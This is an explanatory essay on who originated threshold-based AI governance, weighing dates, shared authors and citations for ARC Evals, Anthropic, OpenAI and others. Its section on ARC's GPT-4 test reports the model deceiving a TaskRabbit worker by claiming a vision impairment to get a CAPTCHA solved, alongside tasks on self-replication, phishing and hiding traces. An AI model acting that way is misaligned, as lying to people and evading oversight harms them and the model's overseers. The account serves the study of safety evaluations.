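# Who originated threshold-based AI governance? The evidence of dates, shared authors and citations

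## What threshold-based AI governance is and how its origins can be traced

Threshold-based AI governance is an approach to the risks of advanced AI models in which duties begin once a model reaches a stated level. That level may be a capability threshold, a level of ability at which specified safeguards or restrictions become due, or a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which duties apply. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and took its present name when it became independent.

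The policies have different names. ARC Evals and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose "responsible scaling policy" (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The lower-case term "frontier safety framework" is the generic name for all of them. Governments have since written related rules. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a September 2025 law, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do.

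Accounts of where the idea came from differ. METR writes that it introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published that September under the name ARC Evals, credits much of the content and design to Paul Christiano, who then headed ARC. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for help with framing and language. The newsletter Transformer later credited METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, "among others".

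Crediting a source with an idea raises two questions. The first is whether the idea passed from one identifiable person or text to another (transmission). The second is how differently things would have gone without the supposed source (counterfactual influence). A source can be genuine and still have changed little if someone else would have published the same rule a few months later.

### The novice and the weapon

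Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, worked through the risk that a model could replace an expert adviser and guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer sets a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", at the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer promises to deploy a model with this ability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It also promises to store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot keep both promises should neither deploy nor store such a model until it can.

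A promise of this form is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place. The deployment condition depends on the storage condition because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo that training.

Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder than writing the commitment. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask people with no relevant expertise to make and release a weapon using basic equipment, textbooks and the model, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Participants can attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless proxy. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows where in the process advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024 were question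 sets in chemistry and biology. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. A commitment can therefore include a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest the ability is near.

### Three practices with possibly different origins

The example combines a test with a rule about what follows from it. Writers often merge these with a further practice, using a model's size to decide who must test.

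A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Such tests can be run without setting a threshold. Beth Barnes, who ran the ARC project that became METR, advertised in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (2022) for three to ten contractors to probe how close models were to being able to seek power. The contractors were to simulate a text-based game in which the models tried to gain money and copy themselves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind (2023) published a summary in which the results inform decisions about training, deployment and security.

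Testing can instead be triggered by scale. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do, so the rule is easy to apply but rather crude. Legislators can also set thresholds by company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that builds on an Anthropic framework, which covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

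If-then commitments, in the strict sense, are safeguards triggered by test results. An early example appears in a hiring notice that Barnes posted on 9 September 2022. To illustrate what laboratories might promise, the notice described a rule that a laboratory whose model reaches a certain capability threshold won't train a larger one until it has reached a matching threshold for alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its developers intend). The UK government's October 2023 guidance on *Responsible capability scaling* listed, among good practices, setting risk thresholds and committing to specific mitigations in advance. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own policies.

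Policies combine these elements in different proportions. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Karnofsky examined in 2024 defined capability levels but let the company choose the mitigations for each level case by case, so it specified the "if" in more detail than the "then". A claim about origin therefore has to name the practice it concerns. For example, evidence that ARC was testing models in July 2022 does not show that it originated the compute threshold.

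| Date | Author | Type of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2022 | Barnes, ARC | None: capability tests only |
| 9 September 2022 | Barnes, ARC | Capability, as an illustration |
| 25 May 2023 | Google DeepMind | None set: tests inform decisions |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Capability |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, as ARC Evals | Capability |
| October 2023 | US government | Compute |
| October 2023 | UK government | Risk, for companies to set |
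| May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul summit | Risk, for companies to set |
| 13 September 2024 | Karnofsky | Capability |
| July 2025 | European Union | Capability, for signatories to set |
| September 2025 | California | Compute for scope; capability, for developers to set |
| By 5 November 2026 | Anthropic (draft bill) | Model and company size for scope; foreseeable harm for blocking |

### Dates, people and wording

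A table like this gives priority dates, meaning the earliest documented date of an idea in each source. These dates can rule out borrowing, since no text can borrow from one that nobody had yet written. They are weak evidence of anything more, partly because so much of the early work was private. Karnofsky wrote in September 2024 that he had until then concentrated on private discussion, such as encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments. Where drafts and conversations came first, people may have published the ideas in the reverse of the order in which they had them.

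Web pages also change after publication. On 26 October 2023, METR edited its September post after readers worried that it presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. METR reworded the second paragraph, which now denies this. A historian comparing that paragraph with a text from early October would need the version from before the edit.

Shared people are a second kind of evidence. METR's early home page listed Barnes as running the project and Christiano and Karnofsky as advisers, which connects several of the people usually credited. People also move between the organizations whose texts are being compared. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, notes that one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, two to Coefficient Giving and one to California's Office of Emergency Services. A shared author proves that an idea could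 have passed between two documents, but not that it did, and the field is so small that almost any two documents can be linked through someone their writers both know.

Citations and wording come closest to direct evidence, but a citation is evidence only for what it credits. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all leading developers pause certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It cites ARC Evals in a passage on methods of testing models. The citation is evidence that the paper drew on ARC Evals for the tests, but it doesn't show where the rule about pausing came from.

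The most useful wording for tracing origins is a number, phrase or structure so specific that two authors are unlikely to have chosen it independently. The draft bill that Baker Botts describes would let the government block a model over a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Any drafter might set some threshold for money and casualties, but two who both chose $1 billion and 50 people have probably read the same text. Baker Botts reports that the bill draws on language from California's recent laws.

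The wording of company policies is of limited help in tracing their origins, because it is often vague, and vague sentences resemble one another whether or not anybody copied them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve policies and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word.

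### Four explanations of a resemblance

People usually explain similar frameworks by transmission from one to another. For example, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "already inspired" similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, a claim one could check against the statutes and the drafting record.

Two texts can resemble each other through shared exposure, meaning that their authors met the same ideas or events and neither copied the other. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to the danger of the organism. In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that US agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each. It also refers to biosafety levels and to the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards. Both AI documents could have taken the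 idea of graded levels from biosafety, so their resemblance is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The company policies may still have had some influence, since they had been public for three years.

Authors can also respond independently to the same problem. A paper on evidence-based AI policy proposed a blueprint that would map possible conditions to policy responses, and Transformer saw a "striking resemblance" between this proposal and if-then commitments. Anyone who wants to prepare for an uncertain danger, and has to persuade people who doubt it will arrive, is likely to think of a conditional rule. METR and Karnofsky both recommend such rules because they suit people with opposite views of the risk, which also makes the general idea easy to invent independently. In this case, borrowing is also possible, because the company policies were already well known when the proposal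 appeared.

The remaining explanation is that people give credit for strategic reasons. An organisation gains standing from being known as the originator of an idea. A company may prefer to present its policy as an outside standard, and a legislator may cite a respected body to deflect criticism. None of this requires dishonesty, because people can choose which of several real influences to mention. METR says it introduced the concept, and Anthropic's policy credits ARC Evals. Both are interested parties, so their statements are useful but need support from other evidence.

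More than one of these explanations can be true. In a 2019 note to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), the political scientist Collier points to later work showing that rival explanations may coincide or include one another. For example, an author may have taken a rule from ARC Evals and also had reasons to advertise the fact. A fair comparison therefore needs more precise explanations, such as "chiefly from the ARC Evals draft" and "chiefly from biosafety practice".

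### Weighing a clue

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, set out how to compare such candidates with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Applied to a question of origins, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(clue | transmission) / P(clue | rival explanation)

The odds compare transmission with one named rival explanation, before and after taking the clue into account. P(clue | transmission) is the probability of finding the clue if transmission took place. The ratio of this probability to the probability of finding the clue under the rival explanation determines how much the odds change, so a clue that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't favor either.

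Fairfield and Charman insist that an explanation such as transmission be compared with a concrete rival, rather than just with "not transmission". In their example, a suspect's glove is found at a crime scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

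The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The generic idea is that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release. The fingerprint is an unusual pair of figures that appears in both texts.

| Clue | Rival explanation | Probability under transmission | Probability under the rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic idea | Independent response | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
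| Fingerprint | Independent response | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 |
| Fingerprint | Shared exposure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

If the odds start even, a shared generic idea raises the probability of transmission from 50% to 60%, while a shared fingerprint raises it to 99%. A borrower is less likely to keep the exact figures (0.3) than the general idea (0.9), but the figures are very unlikely to match by coincidence. A fingerprint can therefore nearly rule out coincidence, but it gives almost no evidence of who copied whom. It is also no better than the generic idea at distinguishing transmission from shared exposure, because two authors who both copied a third text would also end up with the same figures.

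The result also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts at 9 to 1 against transmission, and considers independent response the only alternative, ends at about 11 to 1 in favour after the fingerprint, or 92%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that scholars who cannot agree on starting odds begin from equal odds, or report the ratio and let readers apply their own starting odds. They would also reserve "decisive" for ratios of roughly 1,000, which the invented fingerprint does not reach.

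Ratios can be multiplied only if each one takes account of the clues already counted. The probability of clues A and B together, under any explanation, is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Suppose three papers each state that company policies came from ARC Evals, and each statement alone has a ratio of 4 (again an invented number). If three people wrote the statements from separate knowledge, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. But if one person co-wrote all three papers and supplied the statement each time, then once the first paper is known, the other two statements are likely under either explanation. If each has a probability of 0.95 under transmission and 0.90 under the rival, each adds a factor of only about 1.06, and the combined ratio is about 4.5. Starting from even odds, that makes the probability of transmission 82%, compared with over 98% if the three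 statements are wrongly treated as independent.

Many sources on thresholds overlap in this way. Karnofsky's account of his own part in the early work and METR's thanks to him come from people who were working together. Transformer explains the idea largely by quoting Karnofsky, so its credit to him and to METR adds little independent evidence. Fairfield and Charman advise treating similar information from similar sources as a single piece of evidence. For testimony, they ask how likely the source was to make the statement under each explanation. METR would probably claim to have introduced the concept if it had, but it might well make the same claim in good faith if several groups had reached the concept together.

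### Tests from political science

Political scientists use process tracing to reconstruct the causes of single events, and Collier sorts its evidence into four tests. A straw in the wind shifts belief slightly, as when two authors have worked for the same organisation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing does not prove it. For example, the supposed source must have existed before the borrower wrote, at least as a draft the borrower could have seen. A smoking gun confirms an explanation, though the explanation could be true without it. An example is a statute that reproduces a typing error found only in one company's policy. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, as would a complete drafting record showing that a clause came directly and only from one text.

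Single tests of that last kind are rare, and Collier notes that investigators more often get the same result by combining weaker tests. He also warns against applying the classes rigidly. His running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife on him. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if it is exceptionally odd for the man to carry one, but a straw in the wind if it is only somewhat odd. A phrase shared by two AI policies is similarly hard to classify, because its value as evidence depends on how common the phrase already was in the field.

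Fairfield and Charman consider the labels unnecessary, because evidence differs in degree and the ratio already expresses this. The labels translate fairly easily into ratios. A smoking gun is evidence that would be nearly impossible if the rival explanation were true. A hoop test looks for evidence that would be nearly certain to exist if transmission had occurred, so its absence brings the odds of transmission close to zero. For dates, this holds only if the search covered private drafts as well as publications, because a policy published in September may have reached a colleague as a draft in the spring.

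## The first dangerous-capability tests, 2022 to early 2023

Dangerous-capability tests appear in the documents before capability thresholds do, but much of the tests' early history survives only in people's memories. People publicly disputed who began the tests after Anthropic released *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among its co-founders, in late 2024. In it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued that a company that succeeds while taking safety seriously gives its competitors a reason to copy it, which the founders call a "race to the top". Jack Clark gave the example of the Frontier Red Team, Anthropic's group for testing models for severe risks, which he said other laboratories had "cloned almost immediately".

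### Recollections of spring 2022

People who discussed the video online remembered the order of events differently. One of them, a former member of a team at OpenAI, said the team came up with the idea and began to promote it inside and outside the company. This person recalled discussions in spring 2022 between Beth Barnes and Jade Leung, who were both on the team, and thought the idea was mostly theirs. As far as this person could tell, work on the tests then started that summer at all three leading companies. Barnes had worked at two of them, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Filan's (2024) introduction to *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

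Another participant remembered that Leung and someone called Jan proposed the tests in April 2022, and that Barnes started her own group in June. Barnes tried to recruit this participant in August, when the participant knew of no other team doing such work. The team member thanked a "Lawrence" for a correction, so the participant may be Lawrence Chan, who later worked on the tests with Barnes.

The team member and the candidate both had a stake in the story, since the team member was crediting their own former team and the candidate had a connection to Barnes. Both wrote more than two years after the events. Their accounts are not fully independent, because the candidate was replying to the team member and began by agreeing with the dates. The accounts differ on names, which suggests that the candidate was not simply repeating the team member's, but also leaves unclear whose idea it was.

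The recollections fit the one public document from that summer, a notice of 19 July 2022 in which Barnes advertised for contractors, since a group founded in June could well have been hiring in July. But the notice would look the same if Barnes had first heard the idea from someone at another company, so it is better evidence for the dates than for who originated the idea.

### A route that depended on one date

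The team member considered whether OpenAI had got the idea from Anthropic. For a while, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, seemed a possible link because he appeared to have joined Anthropic a few months before the spring of 2022. If Anthropic already had its Frontier Red Team when he arrived, OpenAI might have heard about it through him without the team member knowing.

The candidate then pointed out that Hubinger had joined only in late 2022 and announced the move in January 2023. The team member had misread the dates and withdrew the suggestion.

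With the wrong date, the proposed route passed only a hoop test: Hubinger would have been in the right place early enough, but nobody remembered him passing anything on. The correct date rules him out as the source of an idea that was circulating at OpenAI in April, though somebody else at Anthropic could still have been the source. If a reader had given transmission from Anthropic a 20% chance, half of it through Hubinger and half through other people (the numbers are invented), ruling out Hubinger would leave 10 of the remaining 90 points, or about 11%.

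### What "cloned" could mean

Clark may have meant that competitors set up groups modelled on the Frontier Red Team, but the team member replied that no such group existed at OpenAI or, as far as they knew, at any other company. He may instead have meant that competitors began testing for dangerous capabilities because Anthropic did. The recollections of spring 2022 are evidence against this, though only for OpenAI and only if they are accurate.

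Another participant, who admitted to perhaps not knowing the facts, took Clark to mean the tests and doubted that Anthropic had caused the others to adopt them. This participant thought Google DeepMind had written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* before Anthropic led any race on testing. The objection is rather weak, because the paper's publication date, May 2023, does not show when either company began its internal work.

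What counts as a test is also open to question. The candidate acknowledged that Anthropic might have been working on a project nicknamed "scaring laws" before the summer of 2022. The name is apparently a pun on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. The candidate associated the project with producing many sets of questions, and considered this different in kind from dangerous-capability testing.

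In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Barnes (2023) made a similar distinction, sorting tests by how much work they take and by whether they look for present or future dangers. She said most people in the field were running quick, automated tests for early signs of dangers expected in later models. Her group had instead chosen tests in which researchers probe a particular model for months to find out whether it is already dangerous. If automated question sets count as dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic may have been among the first to run them, regardless of when it formed its Frontier Red Team.

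Anthropic and OpenAI may also have done similar testing because they shared a tester. In 2023 ARC Evals described public partnerships with both companies to evaluate their systems. Working with the same outsiders would likely lead them to use some of the same tests, even if neither copied the other.

### ARC's test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks published in March 2023, gives the fullest early account of such a test at a company. OpenAI had given the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 so that Barnes's group could assess whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

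A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust when running on a rented server with a small amount of money and a language model account. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server and hiring people online for simple jobs.

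In one exercise the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

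Overall, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. The result was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to do its own fine-tuning on the final version. ARC's own standard was stricter than the test, since Barnes asked in her talk whether anyone could induce a model to replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "including via fine tuning".

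Barnes told Filan that her group had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought it couldn't. Fewer such discoveries followed than the group had expected, which was somewhat reassuring. But she still thought nobody had a systematic way to rule out the possibility that an untried technique would make a model much more capable.

The section of the GPT-4 system card on ARC's work describes a dangerous-capability test but contains no rule about what OpenAI would have done if the model had succeeded. It is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had adopted an if-then commitment.

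### Seven months between the model and the report

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it that month. The GPT-4 system card, published about seven months later, does not date ARC's experiments, so they could have taken place at almost any time in between.

Barnes's July 2022 notice had already described a text-based game in which models would try to gain money and copy themselves, and the card describes nearly the same scenario. ARC had therefore worked out the main idea before OpenAI finished the model. The similarity is good textual evidence of a link between the two documents, though it is unsurprising because the same group was responsible for both.

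ARC was slower still to publish its methods. Its first public report on them came later in 2023, about a year after ARC developed them. The report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), whose authors include Barnes, Chan and Paul Christiano, defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new challenges.

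Release dates don't show which company came first either. Willison (2023), a programmer's public log of AI news, lists the GPT-4 technical report and the first release of Anthropic's Claude on the same day, 14 March 2023.

### From tests to standards

By early 2023 Barnes was arguing in public that test results should have consequences. In her talk she said that a company could build a catastrophically dangerous system because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it felt that a competitor would otherwise build something dangerous first. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. If the test were specific enough for companies to agree on safeguards required once a model passed it, it would also reduce the competitive pressure, since no company would expect the others to go ahead without those safeguards. She proposed writing a complete set of standards, having friendly companies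 sign up, and then asking governments to make the standards mandatory.

She illustrated the tests with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that she called one of the most capable then available to the public. The task was to modify the program through which the model acted. The model sensibly searched a file for the relevant code, but the search returned nothing, and the model then invented a summary of matches. Her description of the model suggests that she spoke before GPT-4's release. ARC may already have been testing GPT-4 by then, in which case its private tests used a much more capable model than her public example.

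Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related proposal in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay of 24 February 2023. He wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, decide that a model is safe to release, or withdraw one from use. The essay is evidence that the head of a leading company supported standards for stopping by that date. It didn't specify which capability would trigger a stop or which safeguards would allow training to resume, so it was less specific than the rule Barnes had sketched in her separate hiring notice of 9 September 2022. Altman may have got the idea from Barnes, who wrote earlier and had worked at OpenAI, but neither fact shows that he did. Anthropic made a promise of its own in March 2023.

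### Several inventors at once

Groups that arrive at the same idea within months of each other may not have copied one another. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventors combine elements their culture already contains. Once those elements are available and people have a use for the result, somebody will probably combine them, and often more than one person does.

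Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that many discoveries that look unique are not. A scientist who sees a result in print may abandon the same work, leaving no public trace of a second discovery. Merton still thought individuals mattered, because a great scientist makes many discoveries that would otherwise have required many other people.

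Most of the elements of ARC's test existed before 2022. Security specialists had long used red teams, groups that attack a system to find its flaws. OpenAI traced the concept of self-replication back at least to the Morris worm, a computer program that spread itself in 1988, and cited existing research on why AI systems might seek power. The missing element was a model capable enough to be worth testing. Barnes said that a few years earlier it would not have made much sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself, but by 2023 one could name the step at which it failed.

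Independent discovery at three companies is therefore plausible. But the timing favours neither this explanation nor rapid transmission, since either would produce near-simultaneous starts.

Multiple discovery also requires the discoverers to be independent, which is doubtful here. Barnes moved between the organisations involved, and the team member recalled promoting the tests both inside and outside OpenAI. The three companies that began work in the summer of 2022 may have been acting on one idea that spread quickly. Counting their work as three separate inventions would require evidence that at least two of them had planned the tests before contact with Barnes, Leung or their colleagues.

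### What a priority date can establish

Calculus is another example of publication reversing the order of invention. Newton had developed his methods by the mid-1660s, but Leibniz published first, in 1684. Without Newton's manuscripts, we would think Leibniz had invented calculus first.

A document that contains an idea proves that its author had the idea by the time it was written, but not when the author first had it. Group B may therefore have had an idea first even if group A's first document on it is older. Ruling that out requires evidence that B lacked the idea when A wrote, such as a detailed internal safety-testing plan of B's from that time that omits dangerous-capability tests.

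| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Leung and Jan propose the tests | One person's recollection |
| June 2022 | Barnes starts her group | One person's recollection |
| 19 July 2022 | Barnes advertises for contractors | Public notice |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and recruits outside experts | OpenAI's account of March 2023 |
| 24 February 2023 | Altman calls for standards on stopping a training run | Public essay |
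| March 2023 | OpenAI reports ARC's test of GPT-4 | Public system card |

Tests of whether a model can gain money and copy itself therefore originated no later than 19 July 2022, or by that spring if the recollections are accurate. An Anthropic plan for such tests dated before April 2022 would show that Anthropic came first, but not that anyone at OpenAI or ARC had seen the plan.

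## Anthropic and ARC Evals: who proposed the first scaling policy

Anthropic published a policy with capability thresholds a week before ARC Evals described what such a policy should contain, but Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the framework. This is the best-documented case of an idea about AI thresholds passing from one group to another. People at both organizations acknowledged their influences at the time, and several later described how the work began. Their accounts differ on some points, and all of them had some stake in the story.

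### The promise of March 2023

Anthropic promised to write a scaling policy six months before it had one. The promise is a single sentence in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long essay on the company's strategy dated 8 March. Anthropic planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond "a certain capability threshold" only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent outside organisation evaluate its models.

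The sentence closes a passage about a dilemma. Anthropic believed that useful safety research needs the most powerful models, but that building them could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It offered the commitments as one way to handle this dilemma, but named no threshold or standards and credited nobody with the idea.

The idea was already public by then. Beth Barnes's hiring notice of September 2022 had illustrated a rule of this kind, and ARC was working on standards before Anthropic made its promise. On 23 February 2023, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would step back from running the grant-maker to work on AI safety standards. He meant documented expectations that laboratories won't build or deploy systems that a systematic evaluation has found too risky. Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first,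 and governments might do so later. He hoped to help with "the work ARC and others are doing" and reported significant interest from some laboratories.

Karnofsky wrote this before any company had a scaling policy, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. It is good evidence that ARC had a project on standards by February and that companies knew about it, though he didn't name the interested laboratories. His leave began on 8 March, the date of Anthropic's essay, which may be a coincidence.

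In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out the same gap: the companies had promised to assess risks but had not committed to any particular response, such as holding back a model that crossed a "red line" of dangerous capabilities. Less than two months later, Anthropic made an if-then commitment, which includes such a response.

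### What Anthropic published in September

Version 1.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September. The policy covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), which loosely correspond to biosafety levels.

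Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of replicating itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate across a list of tasks. A model would also count if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost could bring it to either level.

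Each level requires containment measures, such as security for the weights, before Anthropic trains a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone uses it. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and no deployment until thorough expert testing had found no risk of catastrophe. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. It also promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

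A model could cross a threshold between two tests without anybody noticing, so the policy includes a margin. In a passage that Karnofsky later quoted as an example of a buffer, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. It designed the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the level that worried Anthropic. Even if a model reached the trigger just after one test and its effective compute grew fourfold by the next, it would still be a factor of 1.5 short of that level.

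Anthropic wrote that it had designed the commitments in the spirit of the framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and it thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and collaboration. In the passage on self-replication, it said it had developed the tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. This last credit is the most useful because it shows who helped with a specific part of the policy, and ARC Evals was already known for that kind of test.

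Anthropic also named "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US as an influence. It identified no specific proposal, so there is no text to compare with the policy.

### Why the order of publication misleads

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its post on responsible scaling policies on 26 September, after Anthropic's announcement. From the dates alone, one would conclude that Anthropic invented the policy and ARC Evals generalised from it. A footnote in the post seems to support this, since it refers readers to Anthropic's announcement, and a citation is normally a sign that the later document drew on the earlier one.

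The footnote is attached to ARC Evals' statement that it had been "consulting with several parties" on such policies. Besides Anthropic's announcement, the footnote lists a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary. ARC Evals was pointing to places where people it had dealings with had discussed responsible scaling, not naming its sources.

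Anthropic's credit to ARC Evals then settles the direction of influence, because Anthropic described the framework as still "being developed" a week before ARC Evals published it. Some invented numbers show how to weigh this credit against the fact that Anthropic published first. Suppose Anthropic was three times as likely to publish first if it devised the framework alone than if ARC Evals devised it, but eighteen times as likely to credit ARC Evals if the framework came from there. Starting from even odds, the result is 6 to 1 in favour of ARC Evals, or about 86%. A company might credit an outsider out of courtesy, but it would be odd to describe an outsider as the developer of a framework it had devised alone.

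The Anthropic and ARC Evals documents both use biological weapons and self-replicating models as their main examples. Both distinguish the protection a developer needs to possess a model from the protection it needs to offer the model to users, and both call for a pause when protection falls behind. Each also has a footnote explaining that "scaling" means more than adding computation. These similarities are unsurprising, since the two organisations acknowledged working together, and they add little to the evidence from the credits.

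METR's post lists five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it contains no numbered safety levels. It leaves each developer to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous, and it warns that different parties might mean different things by "responsible scaling". The levels, the most recognisable feature of Anthropic's policy, therefore look like Anthropic's own adaptation of biosafety practice. The general rule and the tests of self-replication were common to Anthropic and ARC Evals.

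### The founders' account of late 2022

More than a year later, in a filmed Anthropic conversation from late 2024, the company's founders described an earlier stage for which no published document survives. When one founder asked whose idea the policy had been, another answered that "me and Paul first talked about it" in late 2022, specifying Paul Christiano.

Anthropic's transcript doesn't identify the speakers, but this speaker was almost certainly Dario Amodei. An online post, *Anthropic leadership conversation*, labels some of the quotations and attributes a remark made shortly afterwards to Daniela Amodei, another founder. In it, she credited the big ideas to "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared" and many others. Sam and Jared were also founders of Anthropic, so Paul Christiano was the only outsider she named.

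According to Dario Amodei, the conversation began with whether to cap scaling at a particular point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap that somebody would later lift seemed strange, so the participants turned to a series of thresholds. Each threshold would have tests of what the model could do and stricter safety and security measures than the one before. Amodei did not say which participant had suggested the cap or the thresholds.

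Anthropic's promise of March 2023 loosely fits this account. Anthropic wrote of "a certain capability threshold", in the singular, which is closer to the cap than to a series of thresholds. But people often write that way when they haven't settled the details, so the wording is only weak evidence.

Barnes's job advertisement, posted on 9 September 2022, complicates the story further. Its rule, no larger models until alignment catches up, is nearly the same as the cap, and she was then running a project at ARC, which Christiano headed. If Christiano and Amodei first talked in the last months of that year, ARC already had the rule in writing. In that case the rule did not begin with their conversation, though the conversation could have brought the idea to Anthropic or turned an illustration into something a company was willing to do.

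### Leaving the design to a third party

The founders' account also explains why ARC Evals is credited with the policy. Amodei said they had thought it would "go better if it's done by some third party", because other companies would be less likely to adopt a policy from a competitor. Christiano then "went off and designed it". Many features changed along the way, and Anthropic worked in parallel on how the policy should operate. Several founders were heavily involved, and Amodei recalled writing at least one of the many drafts.

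If this is right, Anthropic had a larger part in the origin than its own policy suggests. It helped start the idea, left the design to someone who was useful partly because he was outside the company, and then adopted the result with an acknowledgement.

Given this arrangement, Anthropic's 2023 credit to ARC Evals does not show whether Anthropic simply borrowed the framework or helped conceive it and wanted ARC Evals to present it. The credit is about equally likely in either case. It is still strong evidence that Anthropic did not work alone. Dated messages or drafts from late 2022 could show which explanation is right, but nobody has published any.

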